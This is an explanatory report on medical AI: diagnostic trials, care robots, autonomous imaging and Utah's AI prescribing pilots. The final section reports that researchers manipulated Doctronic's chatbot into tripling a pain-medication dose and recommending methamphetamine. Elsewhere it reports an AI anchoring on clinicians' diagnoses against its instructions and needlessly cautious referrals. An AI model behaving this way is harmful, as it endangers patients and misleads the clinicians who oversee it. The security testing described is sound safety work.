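In the rheumatology trial ALLIANCE, however, physicians who could use an AI tool did no better than those who could not. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Knitza and colleagues gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three published cases of rare disease. Half could use Prof. Valmed, an LLM tool approved for medical use in Europe. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases for physicians with the tool and 35.0% for those without it. The tool alone also got 33.3%, so physicians had little to gain from it. In the trial by Everett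 and colleagues, by contrast, the AI was 12 points better than the unaided clinicians.

Physicians using Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those without it. The tool therefore more than halved the time at about the same accuracy, which is the test in the 2023 exposure rubric. But diagnosing in this trial involved only reading and thinking, and a real consultation also includes time with the patient that the tool would not shorten.

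### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A doctor can misuse AI advice by accepting it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). To illustrate how much each matters, suppose that in 100 cases the doctor alone is right in 75 and the AI alone in 90.

| Who is right at first | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 68 |
| Only the AI | 22 |
| Only the doctor | 7 |
| Neither | 3 |

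A doctor who never changes her mind gets 75 cases right, and one who always follows the AI gets 90. A doctor who could always tell whether she or the AI was right would get 97. To do better than the AI, she has to keep some of her seven correct answers where the AI is wrong, without rejecting too many of its 22 corrections. She can reject at most six corrections if she keeps all seven answers, and at most three if she keeps four. The more accurate the AI becomes, the fewer of these mistakes she can make and still do better than it.

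Doctors in the 2024 trial scored far below the AI they were consulting, which looks like under-reliance or a failure to get the right answer out of the chatbot. In ALLIANCE, Knitza and colleagues found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Physicians were right in 22% of cases before using the tool and 33% afterwards, while their average confidence rose more, from 39% to 57%. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's second opinion and fell in 12 (about 8% of all cases).

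The order in which the clinician and the AI answer affects both of them. People tend to stay close to a suggestion they see first, an effect called anchoring, and Everett and colleagues found that the AI did too. When the clinician answered first, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, even though the AI was instructed to disregard them. When the AI answered first, the figure was 3%. An AI that repeats the clinician's diagnoses offers little protection against the clinician's mistakes.

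### Does the doctor add anything?

If AI alone does as well as a doctor with AI, as these trials suggest, the doctor's review adds cost and delay without adding accuracy, and a doctor who overrules good advice makes the result worse. Cases that only a doctor gets right may also be rare. In the Polish consultations, all five AI systems gave the wrong first diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who saw the case was wrong too.

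Critics reply that the tests leave out most of what doctors do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) argues that text-only comparisons favor the AI by using accounts of the patient that other clinicians have already written. Those clinicians have decided which symptoms to mention and which results matter. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their own trial did not test taking a history, examining the patient or choosing tests. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first and who needs a hospital bed. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur warns that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

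Newer tests partly address this objection. MAI-DxO and the models in the Polish study had to ask for information and still beat the physicians. AI also does well at deciding what to do, at least in written cases. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five cases about managing a patient's care, and its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians with conventional resources and 41% for physicians with GPT-4.

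The objection about examining the patient still stands. In the chest-pain benchmark, a model that requests an examination gets the findings a doctor wrote down, and it gets no result for a test the hospital never ran. The AI depends on the skill of the clinicians whose records it reads. Simulated patients also answer clearly, while real ones may be confused, frightened or unwilling to mention how much they drink. The case for removing the doctor is strongest where the whole input is a digital image, as in mammography, but even there the radiologist still seems to add a little.

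Evidence from working hospitals is scarce. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support tool built on several LLMs, in a busy emergency department. Of the 1,138 patients, some went to a unit with the tool and the rest to one without it. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and the share of doctors using the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each hour on shift, so after eight hours they were about 7% of their starting value (0.72⁸ ≈ 0.07).

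## Why is physical care harder to automate than diagnosis?

In the tests of AI diagnosis, people had usually examined the patient, drawn blood or positioned the patient for a scan before the software started. Machines have made much less progress with this physical work than with diagnosis. Surgeons still control surgical robots, and the robots on hospital wards mostly carry things.

Orderlies rank last in the exposure scores, which fits this pattern. But a low score means only that language software can't speed up the work, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* notes that robots may still matter in low-scoring occupations. The scores alone are therefore not enough reason to expect physical care to be automated late.

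### Moravec's paradox

The best-known reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless, such as grasping and walking, are hard for machines, while some skills people find hard are easy for machines. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests, but it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution, which has had far longer to refine movement than abstract reasoning. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

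On this view, AI should learn a radiologist's work before a nursing aide's, even though radiologists train for more than a decade and aides train for weeks.

The paradox is a weak basis for a forecast, though. In the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested it. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for people and easy for computers, or the reverse. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Leaving these out makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example until deep learning suddenly improved it in about 2012. Reading an X-ray depends on vision, so in 1988 the paradox would have counted against automating it.

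### Getting a frail patient out of bed

Moving a patient from bed to chair illustrates the specific obstacles. For example, an aide might help an 84-year-old woman who is recovering from pneumonia and has a weak left leg and a drip in her arm. A robot doing this alone would have to manage every stage below.

| Stage | Sense | Decide | Do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Position of the chair, drip line and bed brakes | Whether she is fit to try, and on which side | Clear the floor, lower the bed, put the chair on her stronger side |
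| Sit up | Pain, dizziness, how well she holds herself up | Whether to wait or lay her back down | Roll her and bring her legs over the edge |
| Stand | How much weight each leg is taking | How hard to lift, from moment to moment | Support her trunk and stop her left knee from buckling |
| Turn and sit | Whether her feet are turning with her body | When to lower her | Lower her slowly without pulling on the drip |

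An aide helping a patient out of bed does much of the work by touch, and corrects her grip within a fraction of a second if the patient's knee gives way. The patient may also move on her own, such as by grabbing the bed rail or sitting down too early.

Software that reads the same woman's chest X-ray gets one image file. A radiographer has already positioned her, asked her to hold her breath and chosen the exposure. The image doesn't change while the software works on it, and the output is a few lines of text that a radiologist can correct before anyone acts on them. Reading the X-ray takes far more medical knowledge than caring for her physically, but the software needs no body, sense of touch or quick reactions.

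### Data, variety, harm and hardware

Hospitals store the scans and notes that diagnostic AI learns from, but they don't record what an aide feels in her hands while helping a patient stand up. Surgery is better documented than nursing, but *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for one phase of gallbladder removal, contains only about 20 hours of recordings from 34 pig organs.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) explain one reason for the data shortage in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. The da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot, records the surgeon's movements as a by-product. When surgeons hold the instruments themselves, the only record is video, and in a US sample from 2012 to 2019 they held the instruments in about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations. Data on touch are scarcer still. According to the review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning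 for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, most surgical robots trained by trial and error rely on vision alone. Simulators could supply more practice, but they don't yet fully reproduce bleeding, smoke or the way tissue deforms.

Researchers also can't test a robot on old cases the way they test a diagnostic AI, because a robot's small error changes what its camera shows next, and a recording can't reveal how the robot would respond. Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of their control software in a simulator. As they let training adjust more of the software's vision network, the software became better at predicting the surgeon's recorded movements, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%.

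Patients' bodies also vary. The survey *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration* describes a blood-drawing device that succeeded with 97% of people with easy veins and 87% of those with difficult ones. Patients' rooms vary too, because chairs, drip stands and visitors' bags move from day to day.

Review prevents harm less easily in physical care than in diagnosis. A misread X-ray can kill, but a radiologist has a chance to catch the mistake first. Nobody can undo a fall or a cut artery, so a clinician can't wait until a machine has lifted a patient to review its work, as she can with a note. She has to watch the lift and be ready to step in, which may take as long as doing it herself. Stepping in is also difficult, and the reinforcement-learning review lists the safe transfer of control mid-task as an unsolved problem.

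Hardware adds a cost that software mostly avoids. A company can copy a program for almost nothing, but every ward needs its own robot. Suppose, using invented prices, that a robot costs €60,000 a year to lease and maintain and does 20 bed-to-chair transfers a day, which is about €8 per transfer. An aide who earns €20 an hour and takes six minutes costs €2 per transfer, so the robot would need to do about 80 a day to break even, or about 40 if each patient needs two aides. A robot therefore has to be busy with one job or do several.

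### Robots in the operating room

Most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy and only copy the surgeon's movements at the controls, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that the newest da Vinci received European clearance in September 2026 for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling. The surgeon still performs the operation with these improved instruments.

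The best-known autonomous system is SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins University. *SRT-H* (2025) covers only the phase of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery, though news reports often describe the system as removing gallbladders. One level of the software uses the camera images to produce an instruction in plain language, such as to move the left gripper closer, and the other turns the instruction into movement. The researchers trained it on about 18,000 short demonstrations, including deliberate mistakes followed by recoveries. It then completed the phase without human help on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen before.

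All eight organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. Eight successes also don't establish high reliability, since a system with a true success rate of 69% would manage eight in a row about one time in twenty. Long operations are harder to complete reliably because every part has to work. The clipping and cutting phase has 17 tasks, and a robot that completed each one 99% of the time would complete all 17 only 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷). SRT-H's ability to recover from its own mistakes is therefore very important.

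Yee and colleagues then moved to tests on live animals. They fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits (135 minutes in all), and trained software to control two robot arms. The robot then operated on four other rabbits. In three, it grasped, lifted and cut off the appendix in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, a safety limit stopped it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

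The surgeon had placed the instruments and pressed a key to tell the robot when to move to the next stage. Software was supposed to decide this from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of steps because the operating room camera produced different images from those it was trained on. The robot performed the movements better than it recognized where it was in the operation. Differences between operating rooms can therefore cause software to fail even when the robot has the physical skill.

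Researchers are also testing cheaper, general-purpose robots. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes how a surgeon remotely controlled a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. A person made every decision, so the study measured what the hardware could do. Both operations succeeded, though the second involved minor bleeding and bile spillage. The first took 56 minutes of active control and the second took 32. The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second, and surgeons placed the clips by hand because the robot had no suitable tool.

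The G1 was also imprecise. In Liang and colleagues' test, its instrument tip strayed by about 10 mm when tracing a circle 80 mm across, while established surgical robots have errors of about 1 mm. On a standard training exercise, moving pegs across a board, medically trained participants averaged 118 seconds with a da Vinci surgical robot, 560 with the G1, a general-purpose humanoid, and 878 with ordinary hand-held keyhole instruments.

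None of these systems is in routine use. In human patients, surgeons still perform robot-assisted operations manually, and *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes autonomy in soft-tissue surgery as limited to selected subtasks, such as suturing and clipping.

### Blood draws and errands

Blood-drawing robots are closer to ordinary practice. In August 2026, the FDA authorised Aletta, made by the Dutch company Vitestro, the first robot in the US to draw blood without hands-on help. According to *FDA approves a blood-draw robot that can find a vein* (Mayer, 2026), the robot finds a vein with near-infrared light and ultrasound, checks that it is not an artery, cleans the arm, inserts the needle, changes the tubes and puts on a bandage. If it finds no suitable vein, it does not try. A phlebotomist, a person trained to draw blood, starts each session and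 stays within reach.

Vitestro reports a trial of 1,633 patients in Dutch outpatient departments, in which the first needle stick succeeded 94.5% of the time when its robot, Aletta, had identified a suitable vein. This rate excludes patients the robot turned away, so if it turned away one in ten, for example, its success rate among all patients would be about 85%. The FDA calls Aletta comparable to or better than trained phlebotomists, but also only when it has identified a suitable vein. As epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) notes, a person still handles everyone the device screens out, and those are probably the patients whose blood is hardest to draw.

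Authorisation has not yet led to routine use in the United States. LabMedica reports that Aletta is in clinical and pre-commercial use in Europe and that Vitestro plans a trial in the United States before selling the device there. A hospital in Shanghai installed a different robot in September 2021. *Intelligent blood collection robot* reports a 94.3% success rate among 6,255 patients there who agreed to use it.

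Whether such robots save labour depends on how many devices one person can supervise. Vitestro hopes that one person will oversee up to three, but Albert reports in *CAP Today* that a planned Mayo Clinic study will probably use one supervisor per device. At that ratio, the robot saves no staff time. One supervisor overseeing three devices, each half as fast as a phlebotomist, would do the work of one and a half phlebotomists.

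Robots on hospital wards have started with errands rather than hands-on care. Nurabot, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, completed a field trial at a Taichung hospital in 2025. NVIDIA, whose technology runs the robot, says it has moved beyond the pilot phase into more hospitals. TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reports that it saves each nurse two to three hours a day by handling transport and logistics. That is at least a quarter of an eight-hour shift, which seems high for such tasks, and a controlled trial would give a better estimate. The project's next robot hands instruments to surgeons. Robots for personal care come last, and the hospital's honorary superintendent told the Taipei Times (2025) in December 2025 that they had yet to be developed.

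An Italian trial has similar limits. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) reports that Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre-tall robot, can bring a patient a bottle of water, guide them to treatment or stand in for a doctor working remotely. It started work in April 2026 on a Milan ward for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses them. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that a remote operator controlled the robot at first, that autonomous operation was planned from July, and that staff had not considered letting it give patients their pills.

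### Machines that already treat patients

Physical care as a whole can't be beyond automation, because machines have done some of it for decades.

| Device | First used in patients' care | What it does by itself | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | 1940s | Pumps blood through a filter and monitors pressure and flow | Inserts the needles or connects the tubes |
| Pacemaker | 1950s | Detects a missing heartbeat and sends a pulse | Implants the device and adjusts its settings |
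| Laboratory analyser | 1950s | Mixes blood samples with chemicals and measures the result | Draws the blood and labels the tube |
| Self-adjusting insulin pump | 2010s | Reads glucose every few minutes and changes the dose | Replaces the sensor and tubing, and usually enters meals |

Some of these devices act on the body without anyone approving each action, and a mistake can kill. They all have a standard connection between the machine and the patient. Once a surgeon has placed the wire in the heart, a pacemaker only reads an electrical signal and sends a pulse. Its task is the same whether the patient is tall, confused or lying on her left side. The laboratory analyser handles a tube of known size instead of the patient.

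The people in the last column do the unstandardised work of connecting each patient's body to the machine. A radiographer does the same for the software that reads chest X-rays. Aletta is unusual because it automates part of this work, which it does by excluding patients whose bodies are unsuitable.

Whether work is standardised is therefore a better guide to what machines can do than whether it is mental or physical, at least among physical tasks. Engineers can automate a task by making the work more uniform or the machine more adaptable. According to Medical Device Developments, STAR, an earlier Johns Hopkins robot that operated on a live pig in 2022, needed specially marked tissue and a predetermined plan. SRT-H instead adapts to each organ. A hospital could also standardise the bed-to-chair transfer with identical rooms and a hoist on a ceiling rail, though someone would still have to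 fit the sling.

Standardisation predicts automation less well for mental tasks. The emergency records in the Boston study varied widely, yet o1 handled them well. LLMs have made untidy text much less of an obstacle, but no technology has yet done the same for untidy rooms and bodies. Standardisation is also not enough to get a physical task automated. A vaccination in the upper arm is among the most standardised kinds of hands-on care, but nurses still give most of them, probably because each takes seconds and a robot would save almost nothing.

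### Will robots close the gap in the next decade?

The optimistic case for automating physical care starts with computer vision, which advanced quickly once researchers ran deep learning ideas, largely from the 1980s, on graphics chips. Narayanan warns against relying on Moravec's paradox for reassurance about robotics, because a similar breakthrough could come at any time. The shortage of data may also be easing. Yee and colleagues needed only 135 minutes of recordings from live animals, and their sensors clip on to instruments surgeons already own. Surgeons also performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, each of which left a record of movement that could be used for training if hospitals and the manufacturer shared it. A humanoid robot that did many tasks, such as fetching supplies and lifting patients, would spread its cost over all of them.

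Sceptics can point to the same experiments. Yee and colleagues also tried GR00T-H, a general model trained on medical robotics data, and in their simulator it never closed the instrument's jaws on tissue. Training first on dead rabbits made almost no difference once the software had trained on half of the recordings from live ones. If skills transfer this poorly, engineers may have to collect new data for every procedure. Proving safety will also take time. To be 95% confident that a robot fails seriously in fewer than one operation in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 consecutive operations without a serious failure, and the animal studies have had a handful.

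Even a breakthrough would take years to reach patients. Narayanan gives the example of Waymo, whose self-driving cars began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago and have only recently become common in some cities. Hospitals would have to buy the machines, run trials and train staff to supervise them. For a ten-year forecast, this delay probably matters more than the date of the breakthrough.

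By the mid-2030s, robots will probably do much of the outpatient blood drawing, carry most supplies in large hospitals and perform some steps of common operations while a surgeon watches. A robot that gets a frail patient out of bed with nobody else in the room seems much less likely by then. A robot that takes most of the patient's weight while an aide guides her could come sooner, and would free one aide on wards where the job now needs two.

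## Where may AI act without a clinician's approval?

Surgeons supervise their robots, and doctors sign the notes that AI drafts. Software that diagnoses or prescribes without a clinician's approval is still rare. Regulators have allowed it for an eye test in the United States, for normal chest X-rays and mammograms in Europe, and for some prescriptions in Utah.

### Two routes for imaging software

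The FDA requires more evidence for radiology software that works without a physician, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. With assistive software, a licensed physician must read the scan and sign the report, and the maker only has to show that the software performs as well as a product already on the market. The maker of autonomous software must also show that it will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurry one or one from an unusual scanner. The FDA has cleared more than 700 radiology models, but only a few may work without a physician reading the image.

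The extra evidence for autonomous AI takes the place of a physician's check. If nobody reviews the output, a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, a mistake that a person would dismiss at a glance. Accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital the developers did not use. Of the models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital.

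The assistive route relies on physicians to catch such errors, but they don't always do so. In a 2004 trial that Mousa cites, 20 breast-screening specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of the specialists with prompts seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer. That software was far weaker than today's, and in the Swedish screening trial radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. But the 2004 result suggests that the gap in evidence between the two routes may be wider than the gap in risk.

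### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the retina, often without early symptoms, so doctors advise regular eye checks. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to check for this damage without a clinician interpreting the result. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months.

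The patient must be an adult with no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, and the photographs must be at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Mousa writes that if glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil the photographs, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye-care professional.

The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. Sensitivity was 87% and specificity 91%, measured against expert readings of more detailed images. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have disease that needs a specialist. The software would refer 87 of them and miss the other 13, who would be told to come back in a year. It would also refer about 84 of the 900 patients without such disease, so roughly half of all referrals would be unnecessary. These extra referrals are a minor drawback if many patients would otherwise get no eye test at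 all.

IDx-DR had to go through the FDA's process for new kinds of device because nothing comparable was on sale. Makers of later eye screeners could compare their products with it, so the first company had to prove the most. Clinics have been slow to adopt these screeners, and billing claims suggest that they test only a small share of eligible patients this way.

### Normal chest X-rays and mammograms in Europe

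ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays. If the software is highly confident that an X-ray shows no abnormality, it issues the final report. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist.

A 2023 study in *Radiology* tested ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software passed 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays to a radiologist, while the hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3% of them as abnormal. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the whole set. It is safe partly because it leaves more than nine-tenths of the X-rays to radiologists. It could clear a larger share in primary care, where more X-rays are normal. ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, starts each hospital with an audit of past scans and a supervised period, and there is little public evidence on how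 many hospitals have moved on to unsupervised reporting.

Vara, the Berlin company whose software was used by radiologists in the German PRAIM study, received a similar certificate for mammograms on 2 September 2026. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026), the software may report an examination as clearly normal without a radiologist but must refer all others to one. The software is certified in Class IIb, the second-highest of Europe's four risk classes for medical devices.

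The published evidence for this use is somewhat indirect. PRAIM measured how well radiologists did with the software's help, but the new certificate covers mammograms that no radiologist will see. The Norwegian simulation is closer to the new use because AI cleared the low-risk scans, but it used past examinations.

Vara also built a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate. If these measures move outside set limits, the system can stop the autonomous reports at that site and send all mammograms back to radiologists. Some measures will react slowly. A site that screens 10,000 women a year finds about 60 cancers, and chance often moves that number by eight or more, so a 10% fall in detection could go unnoticed for years. Changes in equipment, or in the share of scans the software classifies as normal, should show up much sooner.

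The certificate lets Vara sell the function, but screening programmes that require two radiologists would have to change their rules before using it. The certificate dates only from September, so it is too early to measure uptake.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

State licensing law normally reserves prescribing for people. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend particular rules while a company tests a product. In October 2025, the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health chatbot company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the pilot on 6 January and called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The pilot allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions, the task that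 the 2023 exposure ratings class as fully exposed but that Anthropic had not observed Claude doing.

The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out each step of a prescription renewal. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI compares the details with Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and whether the drug is working. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or the case is complicated, it passes the request to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an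 AI and can refer it to a physician. Each renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The list of about 190 medicines includes common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances and injections. The AI can't start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

Physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the AI was still assistive at that point.

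Utah published results for the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the percentages from the state's data sheet, which convert to the following counts per 100 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as laboratory results | 6 |
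| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
| Refer to a physician | Thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

Published agreement rates differ because they count different things. The physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. Fierce Healthcare also reports 97%, which adds the renewals that a second physician accepted after the first had asked for more information. Across all requests, including referrals, the AI and the first physician agreed about 85% of the time. The 91% is the best guide to safety, since an unsafe renewal can hurt someone and a needless referral mostly wastes time. The 97% is biased upward because the second physician reviewed only disagreements, which could only raise the rate.

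Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, though the state has since started an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement with the AI can't show whether it missed something, such as a worrying blood test in a hospital record it never saw.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed. This evidence is reassuring but weak, because even if none of 250 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250).

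### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor should consider the dose, side effects and whether the medicine still works. Patients who renew without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

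The state refused the next day. Officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was worried about renewals without a physician, which are the purpose of the later phases.

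In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) conceded that missing records matter most in chronic illness, where the question is often whether a patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last visit. But it argued that ordinary renewals often rely on little information too. Clinicians covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with limited review, and most states let pharmacists give emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

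The office therefore decided not to require access to patients' health records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and a requirement would have shut many of them out. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

The same memorandum proposed tighter rules for riskier medicines. Flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, would come off the list. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal and see a physician after about 90 days. The office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposed requiring laboratory results for blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, so the original list was probably too broad.

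### Nolla's first prescriptions for acne

A prescription renewal continues a decision a doctor has already made. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Utah let an AI from Nolla Health make the initial treatment decision for adults with mild to moderate acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Patients who need other drugs or do not improve go to a clinician.

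ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of oversight.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every referral and side effect | Not set |

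To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The third stage can't begin before 28 December. The agreement target is demanding, but meeting it with so few patients wouldn't be conclusive. A system with a true agreement rate of only 90% would still reach 95 out of 100 about one time in 17.

Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. Utah involved members of the licensing board this time. The state added two other pilots in October, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

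### What the delegated decisions have in common

| System | What the AI may decide alone | What goes to a person | Next chance to catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | No specialist needed this year | Positive results and poor photographs | Next test, in 12 months |
| ChestLink | The chest X-ray is normal | Every other X-ray | No fixed date |
| Vara | The mammogram is clearly normal | Every other mammogram | Next screening round, usually in two years |
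| Doctronic, after its first phase | Renew the same medicine | Doubtful or complicated requests | The pharmacist, or the next renewal within 90 days |
| Nolla, after its first stage | Start a skin treatment for acne | Other drugs and poor results | Weekly check-in |

Each system handles one narrow question and refers uncertain cases to a person. The systems also have little power to turn patients away. Doctronic's AI can approve a renewal, but a physician decides any case it doesn't approve. The imaging systems can end a case only by finding nothing wrong, so their most dangerous mistake is missing a disease.

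These mistakes are easier to correct than a fall or a cut artery, but some are harder to reverse than others. A patient can stop using an acne cream within a week, whereas a woman whose cancer the software misses may wait two years for her next mammogram, and the cancer may spread in that time. This helps explain why European regulators let Vara clear only the most obviously normal scans.

Regulators have divided these tasks by case. ChestLink reports some chest X-rays on its own and leaves the rest to a radiologist, who then has fewer easy ones to read. An exposure score can't show this division because it gives the whole task one rating. A forecaster would do better to estimate the share of cases that software can recognise as easy. In the Danish hospitals, that share was 7.8% of chest X-rays, even though the software was excellent at spotting abnormal ones.

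### Criticisms and replies

Utah allowed its pilots on much less evidence than the FDA required for the eye test. Before launch, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its AI chose the same treatment plan as the clinician 99.2% of the time, but urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Supporters can reply that the first phase is a trial in which a physician approves every prescription.

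The critics include the American College of Physicians (2026), which wants strong safeguards and physician oversight, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which backed the board's call for suspension. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a March critique that there was no plan for independent evaluation, which the state's independent review partly addresses. Another concern in the critique is that automatic renewals could lead patients to miss a check-up, because doctors use an expiring prescription to bring people in. Doctronic's contract limits refills without a visit, but how well this preserves the benefit of check-ups depends on how strict the limits are.

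Security is another concern. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that researchers tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The researchers used the company's public chatbot. Utah's version has some separate safeguards, including a list of permitted drugs that would block a controlled substance even if the chatbot recommended it. The list is weaker protection against a patient who lies about symptoms to get a permitted drug, although patients can lie to doctors too.

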